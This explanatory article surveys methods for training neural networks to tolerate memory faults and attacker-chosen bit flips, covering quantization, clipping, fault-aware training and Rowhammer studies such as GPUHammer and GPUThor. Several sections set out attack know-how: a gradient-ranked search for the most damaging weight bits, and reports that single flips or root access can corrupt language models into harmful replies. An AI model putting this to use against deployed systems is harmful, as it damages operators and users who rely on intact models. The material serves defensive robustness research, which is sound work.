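# Training neural networks to withstand faults and attacks: methods, accuracy costs and guarantees

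## What the network must withstand

Robust training is a set of methods for keeping a neural network's answers correct after something has altered its input or its stored numbers. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and produces a score for each possible answer. The network stores the multipliers, called weights, and even a modest image classifier has millions of them.

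Training sets the network's weights. It starts with random values and runs the network on examples with known answers. A formula called the loss combines the network's errors on those examples into one number, which is higher when the answers are worse. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, the loss is low. The weights are then stored in memory, where they normally stay fixed while the network is in use.

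Standard training does not prepare a network for conditions absent from training. An image change too faint for a person to notice can make a correct answer wrong, as can a few bit errors in the memory that holds the weights. Fault-aware training simulates memory and hardware errors while the network learns, and adversarial training uses perturbations that raise the loss as much as possible. Both methods require the designer to specify first what the network must withstand.

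### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation is any change to a network's input, weights or intermediate values that was not there in training or normal use. A change to the input, such as sensor noise or a pattern that an attacker has added to an image, affects only the answer to that input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within agreed limits so that the network gets it wrong. A changed weight does more lasting damage, because every later answer depends on it until someone reloads the network from a clean copy. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. The network computes them afresh for each input, so a brief electrical glitch spoils one answer, while a broken circuit can spoil them all. Engineers call any error in stored or computed values a fault, whether it comes from a cosmic ray, a memory chip running on too little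 voltage, or an attacker.

Whether chance or an attacker picks the perturbation often matters more than its size. Suppose a score is the sum of 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of the same size w, some positive and some negative. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about εw√3,072, or 55εw. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose each direction so that all the shifts add up, which moves the score by 3,072εw, even though the inputs look equally noisy in both cases. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, use an argument of this kind to explain why a handful of wrong bits can ruin a network, but add that it may be too simple for some designs.

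### Budgets for images and for weights

A threat model states what may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The "how much" is the perturbation budget, written ε.

Each pixel of a colour image has three values from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may change by as much at the same time. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change some values much more than others. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one of them to change by about 127 on the 0-to-255 scale, or all of them to change by a little over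 2. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well over that budget. Robustness under one of these limits is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other, and neither limit covers the changes caused by a tilted camera or a sticker on a road sign.

For weights, the natural budget is the number of bits that may be flipped, where a flip changes a stored 0 to 1 or the reverse. Rakin and colleagues limit their attack by the number of bits that may differ between the clean and the altered network. Their main example, the image classifier ResNet-18 with 8 bits per weight, occupies 93,516,096 bits. There are roughly 7×10^93 ways to choose 13 of those bits to flip, so nobody can test every combination.

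Random faults are described instead by the bit error rate p, the probability that each stored bit flips. At p = 0.1%, the same ResNet-18 would have about 93,500 wrong bits on average. Unlike the bit budget, which caps the number of flips, p sets only the average, and the actual count varies from one memory chip to the next.

### One flipped bit, worked through

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on which bit flips and how the computer represents the number, so counting bits doesn't measure the size of the change.

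Many networks run with quantized weights, which are stored as small integers, often of 8 bits, instead of floating-point numbers. If a layer's weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, the scheme that Rakin and colleagues use maps the largest weight, 0.1, to 127, so one step is 0.1/127, or about 0.00079. A weight of 0.02 is then 25.4 steps, which rounds to 25, or 00011001 in binary. The lower seven bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, the sign bit, counts for −128.

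| Bit that flips | Stored integer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.0197 |
| The bit worth 1 | 24 | 0.0189 |
| The bit worth 16 | 9 | 0.0071 |
| The bit worth 64 | 89 | 0.0701 |
| The sign bit | −103 | −0.0811 |

Flipping the sign bit does the most harm. It adds −128 to 25, turning a small positive weight into a negative one with four times the magnitude. Still, another weight in the layer might well have had the resulting value, −0.081.

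A 32-bit floating-point number has no such limit. It has a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit fraction. The weight 0.002 is 1.024 × 2^−9. The format adds 127 to the exponent and stores the result, 118, as 01110110 in binary. If the leading 0 flips to 1, the stored exponent becomes 246. The weight is then 1.024 × 2^119, about 6.8×10^35, and it dominates every sum it enters. Rakin and colleagues found that one flip of this kind was enough to stop a floating-point ResNet-18 from working.

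Quantizing weights to 8 bits gives some protection against bit flips, and it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 69.76% to 69.50%. One flip in a quantized weight can change it by at most 128 steps, but this limit holds only while the step size is intact. The whole layer shares one step size, and if the computer stores it as a floating-point value, a flip in its exponent rescales every weight in the layer at once.

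### How real the threat to weights is

With the cap in place, an attacker needs several well-chosen flips. In tests by Rakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 13 flips (the median of five runs) reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.5% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing. For the larger ResNet-50, flipping 11 of its 204 million bits was enough. A hundred random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. One bit in eight is a sign bit, the most damaging position in a weight, so about a dozen of those random flips would have hit one. Since accuracy still barely fell, it evidently matters a great deal which weights are hit.

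The layer where the flips occur also matters, because an error near the input can grow as it passes through the rest of the network. In VGG16, another classifier, sorting small images into ten classes, 20 deliberately chosen bit flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Twenty in the last layer left accuracy at 85%.

The attacker in these experiments knows every weight, can compute gradients and has a small sample of images, but has no training data or correct labels. The team flipped the bits in software, so the experiments measure the damage from flipping those particular bits but don't test whether an attacker could flip them.

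Rowhammer is one way to flip bits in memory. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb its neighbours until a bit changes. A program can therefore alter data that it has no permission to write. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of such faults in neural networks, explains that the attacker usually needs some knowledge of, or control over, where the data sit in physical memory. *DeepHammer* (2020) carried out a Rowhammer attack on quantized networks. The attack took minutes and needed a chain of exact flips, as extra flips lessened the damage. This is consistent with the gap between chosen and random flips, and it makes the attack harder than the number of bits alone suggests.

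Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which use a different type of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 made for workstations. They found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but needed only one at a time. They attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In this format, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 65,536. In the worst of 50 tries per model, each on a different weight, accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. On average, eight tries were enough to destroy almost all the accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

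The GPUHammer attacker needs no special privileges, only the right to run programs on the same card as the victim, which customers of a shared cloud machine may have. The attack also requires error correction to be off. The team saw no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits beside the data. On the A6000, it can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two, but three may go undetected and cause a false repair. Lin and colleagues reported that turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer, but slowed machine-learning work by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia told customers something similar in July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

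The advice held for about a year, until the same University of Toronto group published a much stronger attack in August 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the card until it was reset. (The Hacker News reports one every two hours, based on a day of hammering a single bank.) The group also used such errors to gain root access, which gives full control of the host computer. As before, the attacker needs only permission to run ordinary code on the card.

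The A6000 was the only card on which Lin and colleagues tried to gain root access with ECC on, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave no option to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia notes that the same patterns produced no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory tested. HBM2e is the memory in the A100, a data-centre card, so the attack result does not carry over directly to the machines that serve the largest models.

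GPUThor's break-ins target the computer more than any model on it, but they also endanger the model, because an attacker with root access can generally rewrite its weights outright instead of searching for particular bits to flip. In October 2026, CNN reported on research into an attacker with such access (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The security company Eclypsium did the work with Nvidia, and Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes it as a demonstration that compromised infrastructure can affect a model without ordinary security tools detecting it.

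Operators check a model's files when they load them, but the network runs from the copy in memory. A "sufficiently privileged component" can change that copy after the checks have finished, according to the report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). In one example, the researchers altered the weights themselves. This takes far more access than GPUHammer does. It also leaves the defender with no useful limit to assume on the number of changed bits, because an attacker who can write to memory at will can change more than 13.

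Nearly all the measurements above come from image classifiers, but chatbots run on language models. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched the weight files of Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of freely downloadable language models, for single bits that do great harm when flipped. In their headline case, one flip cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Other flips produced factual errors, weaker reasoning or harmful replies to ordinary questions. The choice of bit mattered here too. Accuracy averaged 57% after flips at random positions and 5% after flips at positions chosen to produce harmful replies. Smaller models were more fragile. The attacker must know the position in advance and already be able to run a program on the victim's machine.

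One bit is far fewer than the 13 needed for ResNet-18, but the number format may explain much of the difference. Yan and colleagues model the weights as 16-bit values, and if those are floating-point numbers, flipping a single exponent bit can do the same kind of damage as in GPUHammer. The difference is therefore weak evidence that language models are inherently more fragile than image classifiers.

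### Three measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, a network classifies 90 correctly without interference, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters each image within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and causes the network to misclassify 35 of those 90. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under the attacks actually tried, is 55%, and robust error is the remaining 45%.

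Suppose also that a mathematical procedure can prove for 40 of the images that the network's answer is right and that no change within the budget alters it. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the network's certified accuracy is 40%.

The true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because both the attack and the proof failed on 15 images. A stronger attack might later break six of them, which would lower robust accuracy to 49% without any change in the network. No new attack can lower the certified 40%, and a better proof method could only raise it.

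Testers measure accuracy slightly differently when weights are altered, because one damaged network classifies all 100 images. For random faults, they draw many sets of flips at a given p, measure accuracy for each, and report the average and preferably the spread. For chosen flips, they look for the single set that reduces accuracy the most. An attacker who alters each image separately can push accuracy to 0%, but Rakin and colleagues count a bit-flip attack as complete once the network does no better than guessing, which is about 10% with ten classes. A score of 10% after bit flips is therefore not evidence that the network kept any robustness.

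### What to write down before training

The designer has to settle a few things in advance, since every later accuracy figure depends on them. What may change: the input, the weights or the activations, and in what number format? By how much, in which distance or count? Does chance pick the perturbation or does an attacker, and if an attacker, what can that person see and run? Usable answers look like these:

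- Every colour value of the input may move by up to 8/255, and the attacker knows the weights.
- Every stored bit of the weights flips independently with probability 0.1%, and nobody chooses which.
- An attacker who has the weights and gradients may flip any 20 bits of the 93.5 million.

On ResNet-18, the second statement allows for about 93,500 wrong bits and the third for only 20, but a network that satisfies the second may still fail the third.

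## Training with random faults injected

Random bit errors are the easiest of these threats to train for, because software can simulate them with a random number generator. During training, a program repeatedly injects these errors into the network, and the weights adjust until most of the errors no longer change the network's answers.

The best-documented version comes from work on saving energy. The power a memory chip uses in operation rises with the square of its supply voltage, so engineers want to keep the voltage as low as possible. Below a certain voltage, though, some cells fail, and the number of failures grows exponentially as the voltage drops. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, train networks to tolerate such failures, extending a method from their earlier *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*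 (2020). If a network tolerates a bit error rate of 1%, its memory can use roughly 30% less energy than at the lowest error-free voltage. Ordinary error correction can't handle that rate, because it repairs only one wrong bit per 64-bit word and 13.5% of words would have two or more.

### One step of random bit error training

The program keeps the weights as floating-point numbers throughout training and makes a fresh 8-bit copy at every step. Each step uses a small batch of training images:

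1. Clip the floating-point weights. Any weight above a limit w_max becomes w_max, and any weight below −w_max becomes −w_max.
2. Quantize the clipped weights to 8-bit integers.
3. Run the batch through the network with the quantized weights and compute the gradient of the loss. This is the clean pass.
4. Flip each bit of the integers with probability p, independently of all the others.
5. Run the same batch through the damaged network and compute another gradient.
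6. Add the two gradients, multiply by the step size, and subtract the result from the floating-point weights, which the flips never touched. Discard the damaged copy.

Training minimises the average of L(w) + L(w̃), where L(w) is the loss with the clean quantized weights and L(w̃) is the loss after random flips. Leaving out L(w) would tend to raise the clean error and make training less stable.

Each training step uses a new random set of bit flips, so adjustments that help against only one set are soon lost, while those that help against most sets build up over thousands of steps. The program has to apply each update to the undamaged weights, or the damage would accumulate. At p = 1%, about 7.7% of 8-bit weights have at least one wrong bit at any given step. If the damage accumulated, almost every weight would have been corrupted at least once after a hundred steps.

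Flipping bits from the start can prevent training from converging, so when Stutz and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes), they wait until the loss without bit flips falls below 1.75. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so by 1.75 it has begun to tell them apart. Before that point the network has little useful behaviour to preserve, and the pass with flipped bits probably adds more noise than guidance.

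### Most of the gain comes from clipping

The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments has 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, so about 440,000 of its 44 million bits are flipped at p = 1%. The table gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies, averaged over 50 random sets of flips.

| Training method (8-bit weights) | Clean error | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
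| Careful quantization only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Per-layer clipping added | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Training with flips at p = 1% also added | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

At p = 1%, clipping lowers the error by 25 percentage points, and the injected flips lower it by another 0.7. The flips help more at higher bit error rates, and they also recover about half of the clean accuracy lost to clipping. A network trained at 1% still works well at 1.5%, so the designer need not know the bit error rate exactly. Stutz and colleagues also use such samples to derive a statistical bound on the true average error under random flips, but the bound does not cover flips chosen by an attacker.

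The gain from training with injected bit flips depends on the task. This training gave a smaller improvement over clipping alone on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs on which the unprotected network has a clean error of 36.5%.

Even the result in the first row of the table depends heavily on the number format. A flipped sign bit changes a weight by half the integer range. If the whole network shares one range, its largest weight sets the size of that change in every layer, even those whose weights are all tiny. With a shared range, the network's error was 86.01% at a bit error rate of 0.05%. Giving each layer its own range cut it to 5.51%, while the clean error barely changed (4.63% against 4.36%).

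Two further changes complete the scheme labelled "careful quantization" in the table. Each layer's weights are stored as unsigned integers over a range from the smallest weight to the largest, and values are rounded to the nearest integer instead of having the fraction cut off. Together these changes lowered the error at p = 0.5% from 24.76% to 11.28%. Rounding matters even more with 4-bit weights. In a clipped 4-bit network at p = 0.5%, it lowered the error from 90.36%, which is no better than guessing, to 7.71%. The clean error was 5.81% without rounding and 5.29% with it, so a designer who tested only clean accuracy would see little reason to prefer either network.

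### Why clipping protects the network

Smaller errors alone don't explain why clipping works, because the range the integers represent shrinks along with the weights. A flipped sign bit therefore causes as large an error as before, relative to the surrounding weights. Dividing all the weights by ten usually changes neither the network's decisions nor its sensitivity to bit flips. In one comparison by Stutz and colleagues, clipping increased the average relative error of the weights.

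Their explanation is that clipping spreads each decision over more weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, and high confidence requires a large gap between that answer's score and the others. An unclipped network can produce this gap with a few large weights, but a tight limit on weight size forces the network to add up contributions from many, so no single weight matters very much. Fewer weights in the clipped network are zero, and more lie close to the limit.

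The confidence figures fit this account. At p = 1%, average confidence fell from 97.4% to 78.4% in the unclipped network, but only from 95.9% to 94.7% in a network clipped at w_max = 0.05.

A more direct test is to train the network to be less confident. Training normally pushes the probability of the correct class towards 100%. With label smoothing, the target is 90%, and the other nine classes share the remaining 10%. If clipping protects a network only when it is also trained to be confident, smoothing should remove much of the protection. In a network clipped at w_max = 0.15, smoothing raised the error at p = 1% from 13.08% to 29.40%, close to the 32.05% of the unclipped network. The clean error rose only from 4.42% to 4.67%. The clipping limit was the same with and without smoothing, so the size of the weights alone can't explain the difference.

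Clipping weights too tightly reduces accuracy even without faults. At w_max = 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and its clean error rose to 7.10%. Weight sizes also differ widely between layers, so a single limit may constrain only a few of them. The per-layer version in the table sets each layer's limit in proportion to its largest weight in an unclipped network, but never below a fifth of w_max.

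Training with injected flips but without clipping produced more unusually large weights, and the resulting network was slightly worse than a clipped one at keeping its confidence under faults. Injected flips and clipping work best together.

### Faults in inputs and activations

Input images and activations pass through the same low-voltage memory as the weights. Images pick up errors once, when the chip stores them, but activations pick up errors after every block of layers, so errors from several places combine in each output.

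Training on damaged weights does little to protect a network against bit flips in its inputs or activations. The network in the last row of the table has an error of 5.62% when 0.5% of its weight bits are flipped, but its error is 22.40% when the same rate of flips occurs in the input and 19.83% when it occurs in the activations.

Stutz and colleagues then injected bit flips into the weights, inputs and activations together during training, at rates of 1% for weights and 0.1% for inputs and activations. This lowered the error to 13.80% with input flips and 13.51% with activation flips, but the clean error nearly doubled, from 4.62% to 9.16%. Most of that increase came from the activation flips. Training with flips in only the weights and inputs gave a clean error of 5.50%, and an error of 9.10% when 0.5% of input bits were flipped. Adding only activation flips to the weight flips raised the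 clean error to 7.66%.

Judging by these numbers, a chip designer would do better to train the network to tolerate faults in its weights and inputs, and to store the activations in memory that runs at a safe voltage. The activations then need a separate memory, which complicates the chip.

### Training on one fixed pattern

Tiny differences in manufacturing determine which memory cells fail first at low voltage. Each chip therefore has its own pattern of bad cells, which stays largely the same from one use to the next. Engineers can measure this pattern and train a network for that chip, as several earlier methods did.

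Stutz and colleagues tested this idea by training a network with a fixed pattern in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong. The network's error was 7.4% on that pattern but 61.6% on random patterns at the same rate.

The network can even do worse when some of the faults go away. Raising the voltage repairs some of the bad cells and creates no new ones, but when the fault rate on the same pattern fell from 2.5% to 1%, the error of an unclipped network rose from 7.87% to 14.14%. With clipping, it rose from 7.41% to 8.50%. Apparently the other weights had adjusted to compensate for the wrong bits, so correcting a bit acted as a perturbation.

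Training with random bit flips prevents this kind of dependence, and the resulting robustness carried over to real hardware. Stutz and colleagues tested a network trained on uniformly random flips at p = 2%, using fault patterns measured on two memory chips. On a chip with scattered faults, its error was 7.58% with about 2.75% of the bits wrong. The other chip had a much less even pattern, with faults lined up in columns and mostly turning 0 into 1, and the error was 7.34% with only 1.08% of the bits wrong. Uneven faults evidently do more damage per wrong bit, but the network remained accurate even though its training had not included such a pattern.

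### Stuck circuits and radiation

Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), who gave fault-aware training its name in *FAT*, studied broken circuits rather than bit flips in stored weights. They used FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In their design, one circuit may compute an entire channel, the grid of activations that a single filter produces from an image. If that circuit breaks, the whole channel can stay stuck at one value.

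Zahid and colleagues' motivating example is a CIFAR-10 network with 1-bit weights and activations that is 84.57% accurate without faults. They fixed each channel in turn at each of its two possible values and measured the accuracy again. Fixing most channels barely changed the accuracy, but fixing one in an early layer reduced it to 50.83%. An average over all channels would have hidden this drop, so they judge a network by its worst channel.

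Zahid and colleagues train for these faults by adding an injection layer to the network. For each image, the layer randomly replaces whole channels with one of the possible stuck values. With a total fault probability of 5% and two possible values, each channel has a 2.5% chance of being stuck at each value. The layer also blocks the gradient through a stuck channel, since changing the weights behind it could not have changed its output. Zahid and colleagues report much better fault tolerance with little effect on accuracy. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, credit the method with preventing 98.49% of critical errors, which are those that change the network's answer, but note that it also triplicates some of the hardware.

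Radiation causes another kind of fault. A neutron from cosmic rays can briefly disrupt a calculation inside a graphics processor without changing the stored weights. Because many calculations share the same circuits, the error is rarely confined to one number and can corrupt a whole line or block of activations.

*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) injects blocks of errors during training, because injecting errors into single activations left the weights practically unchanged and made the network no more reliable. For each batch, the program picks one layer at random and corrupts a block of its output for 75% of the images. Corrupting every image prevented convergence. The largest possible error grows with each pass through the training data, so training starts with mild faults and later includes severe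 ones.

The finished network, which the 2025 study calls DieHardNet, is a version of the classifier ResNet-44 with two changes to its design. It caps every activation at 6, and it applies the cap before normalization, the step that rescales activations using their average and spread. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured how many percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy the network lost when they injected faults into every test image:

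| Version of ResNet-44 | Accuracy lost to faults |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.20 points |
| Activations capped at 6 | 10.60 points |
| Cap and fault training | 9.35 points |
| Cap applied before normalization | 7.73 points |
| Cap before normalization and fault training | 5.92 points |

As with weights, limiting the values helps more than injecting faults. With the layers in the standard order, normalization learns its averages from activations that include the huge injected errors, so the averages are wrong for clean images. With faults present, DieHardNet keeps about 85% accuracy and the standard network about 74%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 92.23% to 91.31%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Cavagnero and colleagues found almost no loss (69.53% against 69.48%).

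The 2025 study reports that DieHardNet makes up to 100 times fewer critical errors than a standard network when individual machine instructions are corrupted as the network runs. On CIFAR-10, 10.65% of these faults changed the standard network's answer, against 0.10% for DieHardNet. With 2,000 injections per network, 0.10% is only two wrong answers, so the true ratio could be quite different. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell about sixfold, from 10.53% to 1.80%.

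Tests with real radiation gave smaller gains. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran both networks on graphics cards in a neutron beam for 50 hours in total, equivalent to about 570,000 years of natural exposure. On an older Nvidia card, the Quadro P2000, DieHardNet made 72% fewer critical errors. On the newer RTX A2000, the standard network made 2.7 times as many critical errors as DieHardNet when error-correcting memory was on, but only 1.19 times as many when it was off. The beam tests compared only the complete DieHardNet with the standard network, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from training.

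### Bits that stay stuck

Some memory cells are permanently stuck at 0 or 1. A weight with one stuck bit can take only half of its usual values. For example, a 3-bit weight can normally be any integer from 0 to 7, but if its middle bit, worth 2, is stuck at 0, it can only be 0, 1, 4 or 5. A weight of 3 (011 in binary) would become 1 (001), although 4 is closer.

*Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (Biswas, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared distance between each weight and the nearest value that its memory cells can still hold. The penalty pulls the weight in the example towards 4 while the rest of the network adjusts. Every four passes through the data, the program also sets the affected weights to their nearest available values.

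Accuracy falls only slightly even at fault rates far above those in the bit-flip experiments. With 20% of the bits stuck, the image classifier VGG-13 with 3-bit weights kept 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one point below its floating-point version. If the faults are independent, nearly half of its weights have at least one stuck bit. On ImageNet, a 4-bit ResNet-18 kept 67.34% accuracy with 10% of the bits stuck, a loss of 2.3 points. An earlier method that only moved weights to the nearest available value kept 90.4% on CIFAR-10 at a 20% fault rate, but it used a different network and 8-bit weights, so the results are only roughly comparable.

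These rates are so high partly because Biswas and colleagues train the network using a map of the stuck bits. Training on one fixed pattern failed badly on random patterns, but it is reasonable here because permanent faults stay where they are. However, the manufacturer has to test every chip and train a separate version of the network for it, which for ImageNet took 20 more passes through the training data. The training also doesn't account for cells that fail later, because they are not on the map.

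### Several upsets during one answer

Intense radiation may flip several bits while a network processes a single input. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by flipping a set number of randomly chosen bits across the weights, inputs and intermediate results.

The most sensitive parts were the 32-bit numbers that hold the network's running sums. Their top bits are normally unused, so a flip there creates a very large value. Such values made the quantization scale unstable during training. The team therefore stopped injecting faults into these numbers and assumed that hardware would protect them.

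With that protection and a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, fault-aware training let MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, withstand three times as many flips on CIFAR-10. A small network for reading handwritten digits withstood just over 50% more. Neither lost any clean accuracy. However, Vinck and colleagues matched the number of faults in training to the number in each test, so the factor of three doesn't show how well one network would handle a range of fault counts.

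### Repairing weights while the network runs

All these methods train a network to work despite faults. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) also train the network so that software can find and repair damaged numbers during use. Their method is intended for spacecraft, where one particle may flip several neighbouring bits.

During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights towards a shape that a sum of up to 32 fixed cosine waves can nearly reproduce. When the network runs, the software fits those waves to each row. A weight far from the fitted curve is probably faulty, so the software fits the curve again, giving that weight less influence, and replaces the weight with the value on the new curve. It treats the activations the same way. The method needs no spare copy of the weights.

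The six test networks are small, with 18,000 to 70,000 weights. They predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine, so Ma and Bloom measured the typical size of their errors (the root-mean-square error) instead of accuracy. They recorded what share of the bits had to be wrong to raise each network's error by 5%. For the jet-engine network, the new method raised this threshold from 2.3% to 5.3%. Across all six, the median network tolerated 2.04 times as many wrong bits as without protection, compared with 1.62 times for error-correcting memory. Error correction left less excess error than the new method when faults were sparse, but more once bursts of several wrong bits became common.

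Ma and Bloom tested what the repair itself adds by switching it off in networks that had been through the full training. Switching it back on reduced the excess error by about 23% on average. The complete method was 13.7% better than fault-aware training without the cosine penalty or the repair, but showed no gain on one of the six tasks.

Error without faults rose only slightly for most of the networks, with a median increase of 0.3%, but it rose 11.8% for one that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a heated surface. Even undamaged, that network is less accurate than an unprotected one with enough damage to raise its error by 5%, so its higher damage threshold is of little use to anyone who needs the original precision. The repair also about doubles the amount of arithmetic, or more when the network handles one input at a time.

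Ma and Bloom trained with some blocks of inputs or weights set to zero and others with their signs reversed, then tested with bit flips. Training with realistic bit flips instead changed the results by only 3.3% on average. Like the measurements on real memory chips by Stutz and colleagues, this suggests that injected faults need not match real ones closely, as long as they vary and are severe enough. This has limits, since training DieHardNet with errors in single activations didn't help it withstand errors in blocks.

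Whether a network needs such training depends on how often faults occur. Ma and Bloom estimate that memory in low Earth orbit suffers about one flip per million bits per day. At that rate, the boiling-water network would reach its 5% threshold in 1.7 years without protection and 6.0 years with it, each measured from its own error without faults. In an airliner, 10,000 hours of flight would corrupt only about 0.00004% of the bits, too few to matter even for an unprotected network. In orbit, reloading the weights every month from a protected copy would keep the share of wrong bits near 0.003%, about a twentieth of the unprotected network's threshold. Reloading does not help in low-voltage memory, because the same weak cells fail again as soon as the weights are reloaded.

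## Training against bit flips chosen by an attacker

A network that tolerates random bit flips may still fail when an attacker chooses them, because an attacker who can read the weights flips bits only in the few that matter most. Training can counter this by exposing the network to the most harmful flips a program can find, or by penalising whatever makes some weights much more sensitive than others.

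### How an attacker finds the worst bits

For a small change, the rise in the loss is roughly the gradient for that weight multiplied by the change in the weight:

damage ≈ |∂L/∂w| × Δ

In an 8-bit layer, flipping a weight's sign bit always moves that weight by the same Δ of 128 steps, so sensitivity within the layer depends only on the gradient. In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) calculated the product of the gradient and Δ for every weight in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The most sensitive weight scored at least 10,000 times higher than the median, and the top 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total. When they flipped sign bits one at a time, the 100 worst flips raised the loss by an average of 0.031 each, while flips in random weights had no measurable effect.

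The bit search that Rakin and colleagues introduced in 2019 exploits these differences. It ranks the stored bits by gradient, tries flipping each of the top candidates, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and then computes new gradients for the damaged network. The new gradients matter because the flips apparently do more harm together than separately. If each flip added 0.031 to the loss, 25 flips would add about 0.8, which is well below the loss of 2.3 for a network that guesses evenly among ten classes. Yet 25 flips chosen by the search reduced this ResNet-18's accuracy from 95% to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

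### Training on the worst flips

Stutz and colleagues built a similar attack into training. Their attacker knows the weights, the gradients and the number format, and may flip up to ε bits in total but only one in any weight. Training then has to solve a problem with two layers:

min over w of E[ max over ṽ of L(f(x; ṽ), y) ]

subject to d(ṽ, v) ≤ ε, and d(ṽᵢ, vᵢ) ≤ 1 for every weight i

Here x is an image, y is its correct class and f is the network's output. The stored integers are v before the attack and ṽ after it, and d counts the bits that differ. E is the average over the training data. The inner part searches for the flips that raise the loss most, and the outer part searches for weights w that keep this worst-case loss low. The one-flip limit simplifies the search and probably weakens the attack only slightly, since flipping the top bit alone moves a weight by half its range.

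To find harmful flips for a batch of images, the program starts with some random ones and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the damaged network, and move the weights in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Quantize the result, which leaves many integers different from the originals.
3. Keep the ε weights that changed most and restore the others. In each weight kept, keep only the highest bit that changed.

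If the first two steps change a stored weight from 25 (00011001) to 60 (00111100), three bits differ. The third step keeps only the change to the bit worth 32, so the weight becomes 57.

After ten rounds, the program computes a training gradient with these flips in place and adds it to the gradient without flips, as in random bit error training. Each round takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, no matter how many flips the budget allows. The older bit search takes one to two seconds per round and adds only a few flips each time, which makes it too slow to run at every training step.

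### Why the problem is hard to optimise

Flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight too much for a gradient to predict the effect reliably. The permitted sets of flips are also separate points, so a search that moves smoothly and then snaps to the nearest permitted point can easily get stuck. Against a network without special protection, an attack that used 320 flips to raise the loss increased the error to only 8.54%. With the same number of flips, an attack that pushed every image towards one chosen class raised the error to 91.18%, slightly worse than guessing. Training against the weaker attack could leave a network open to the stronger one, but running the stronger attack for all ten classes at every training step would take too long.

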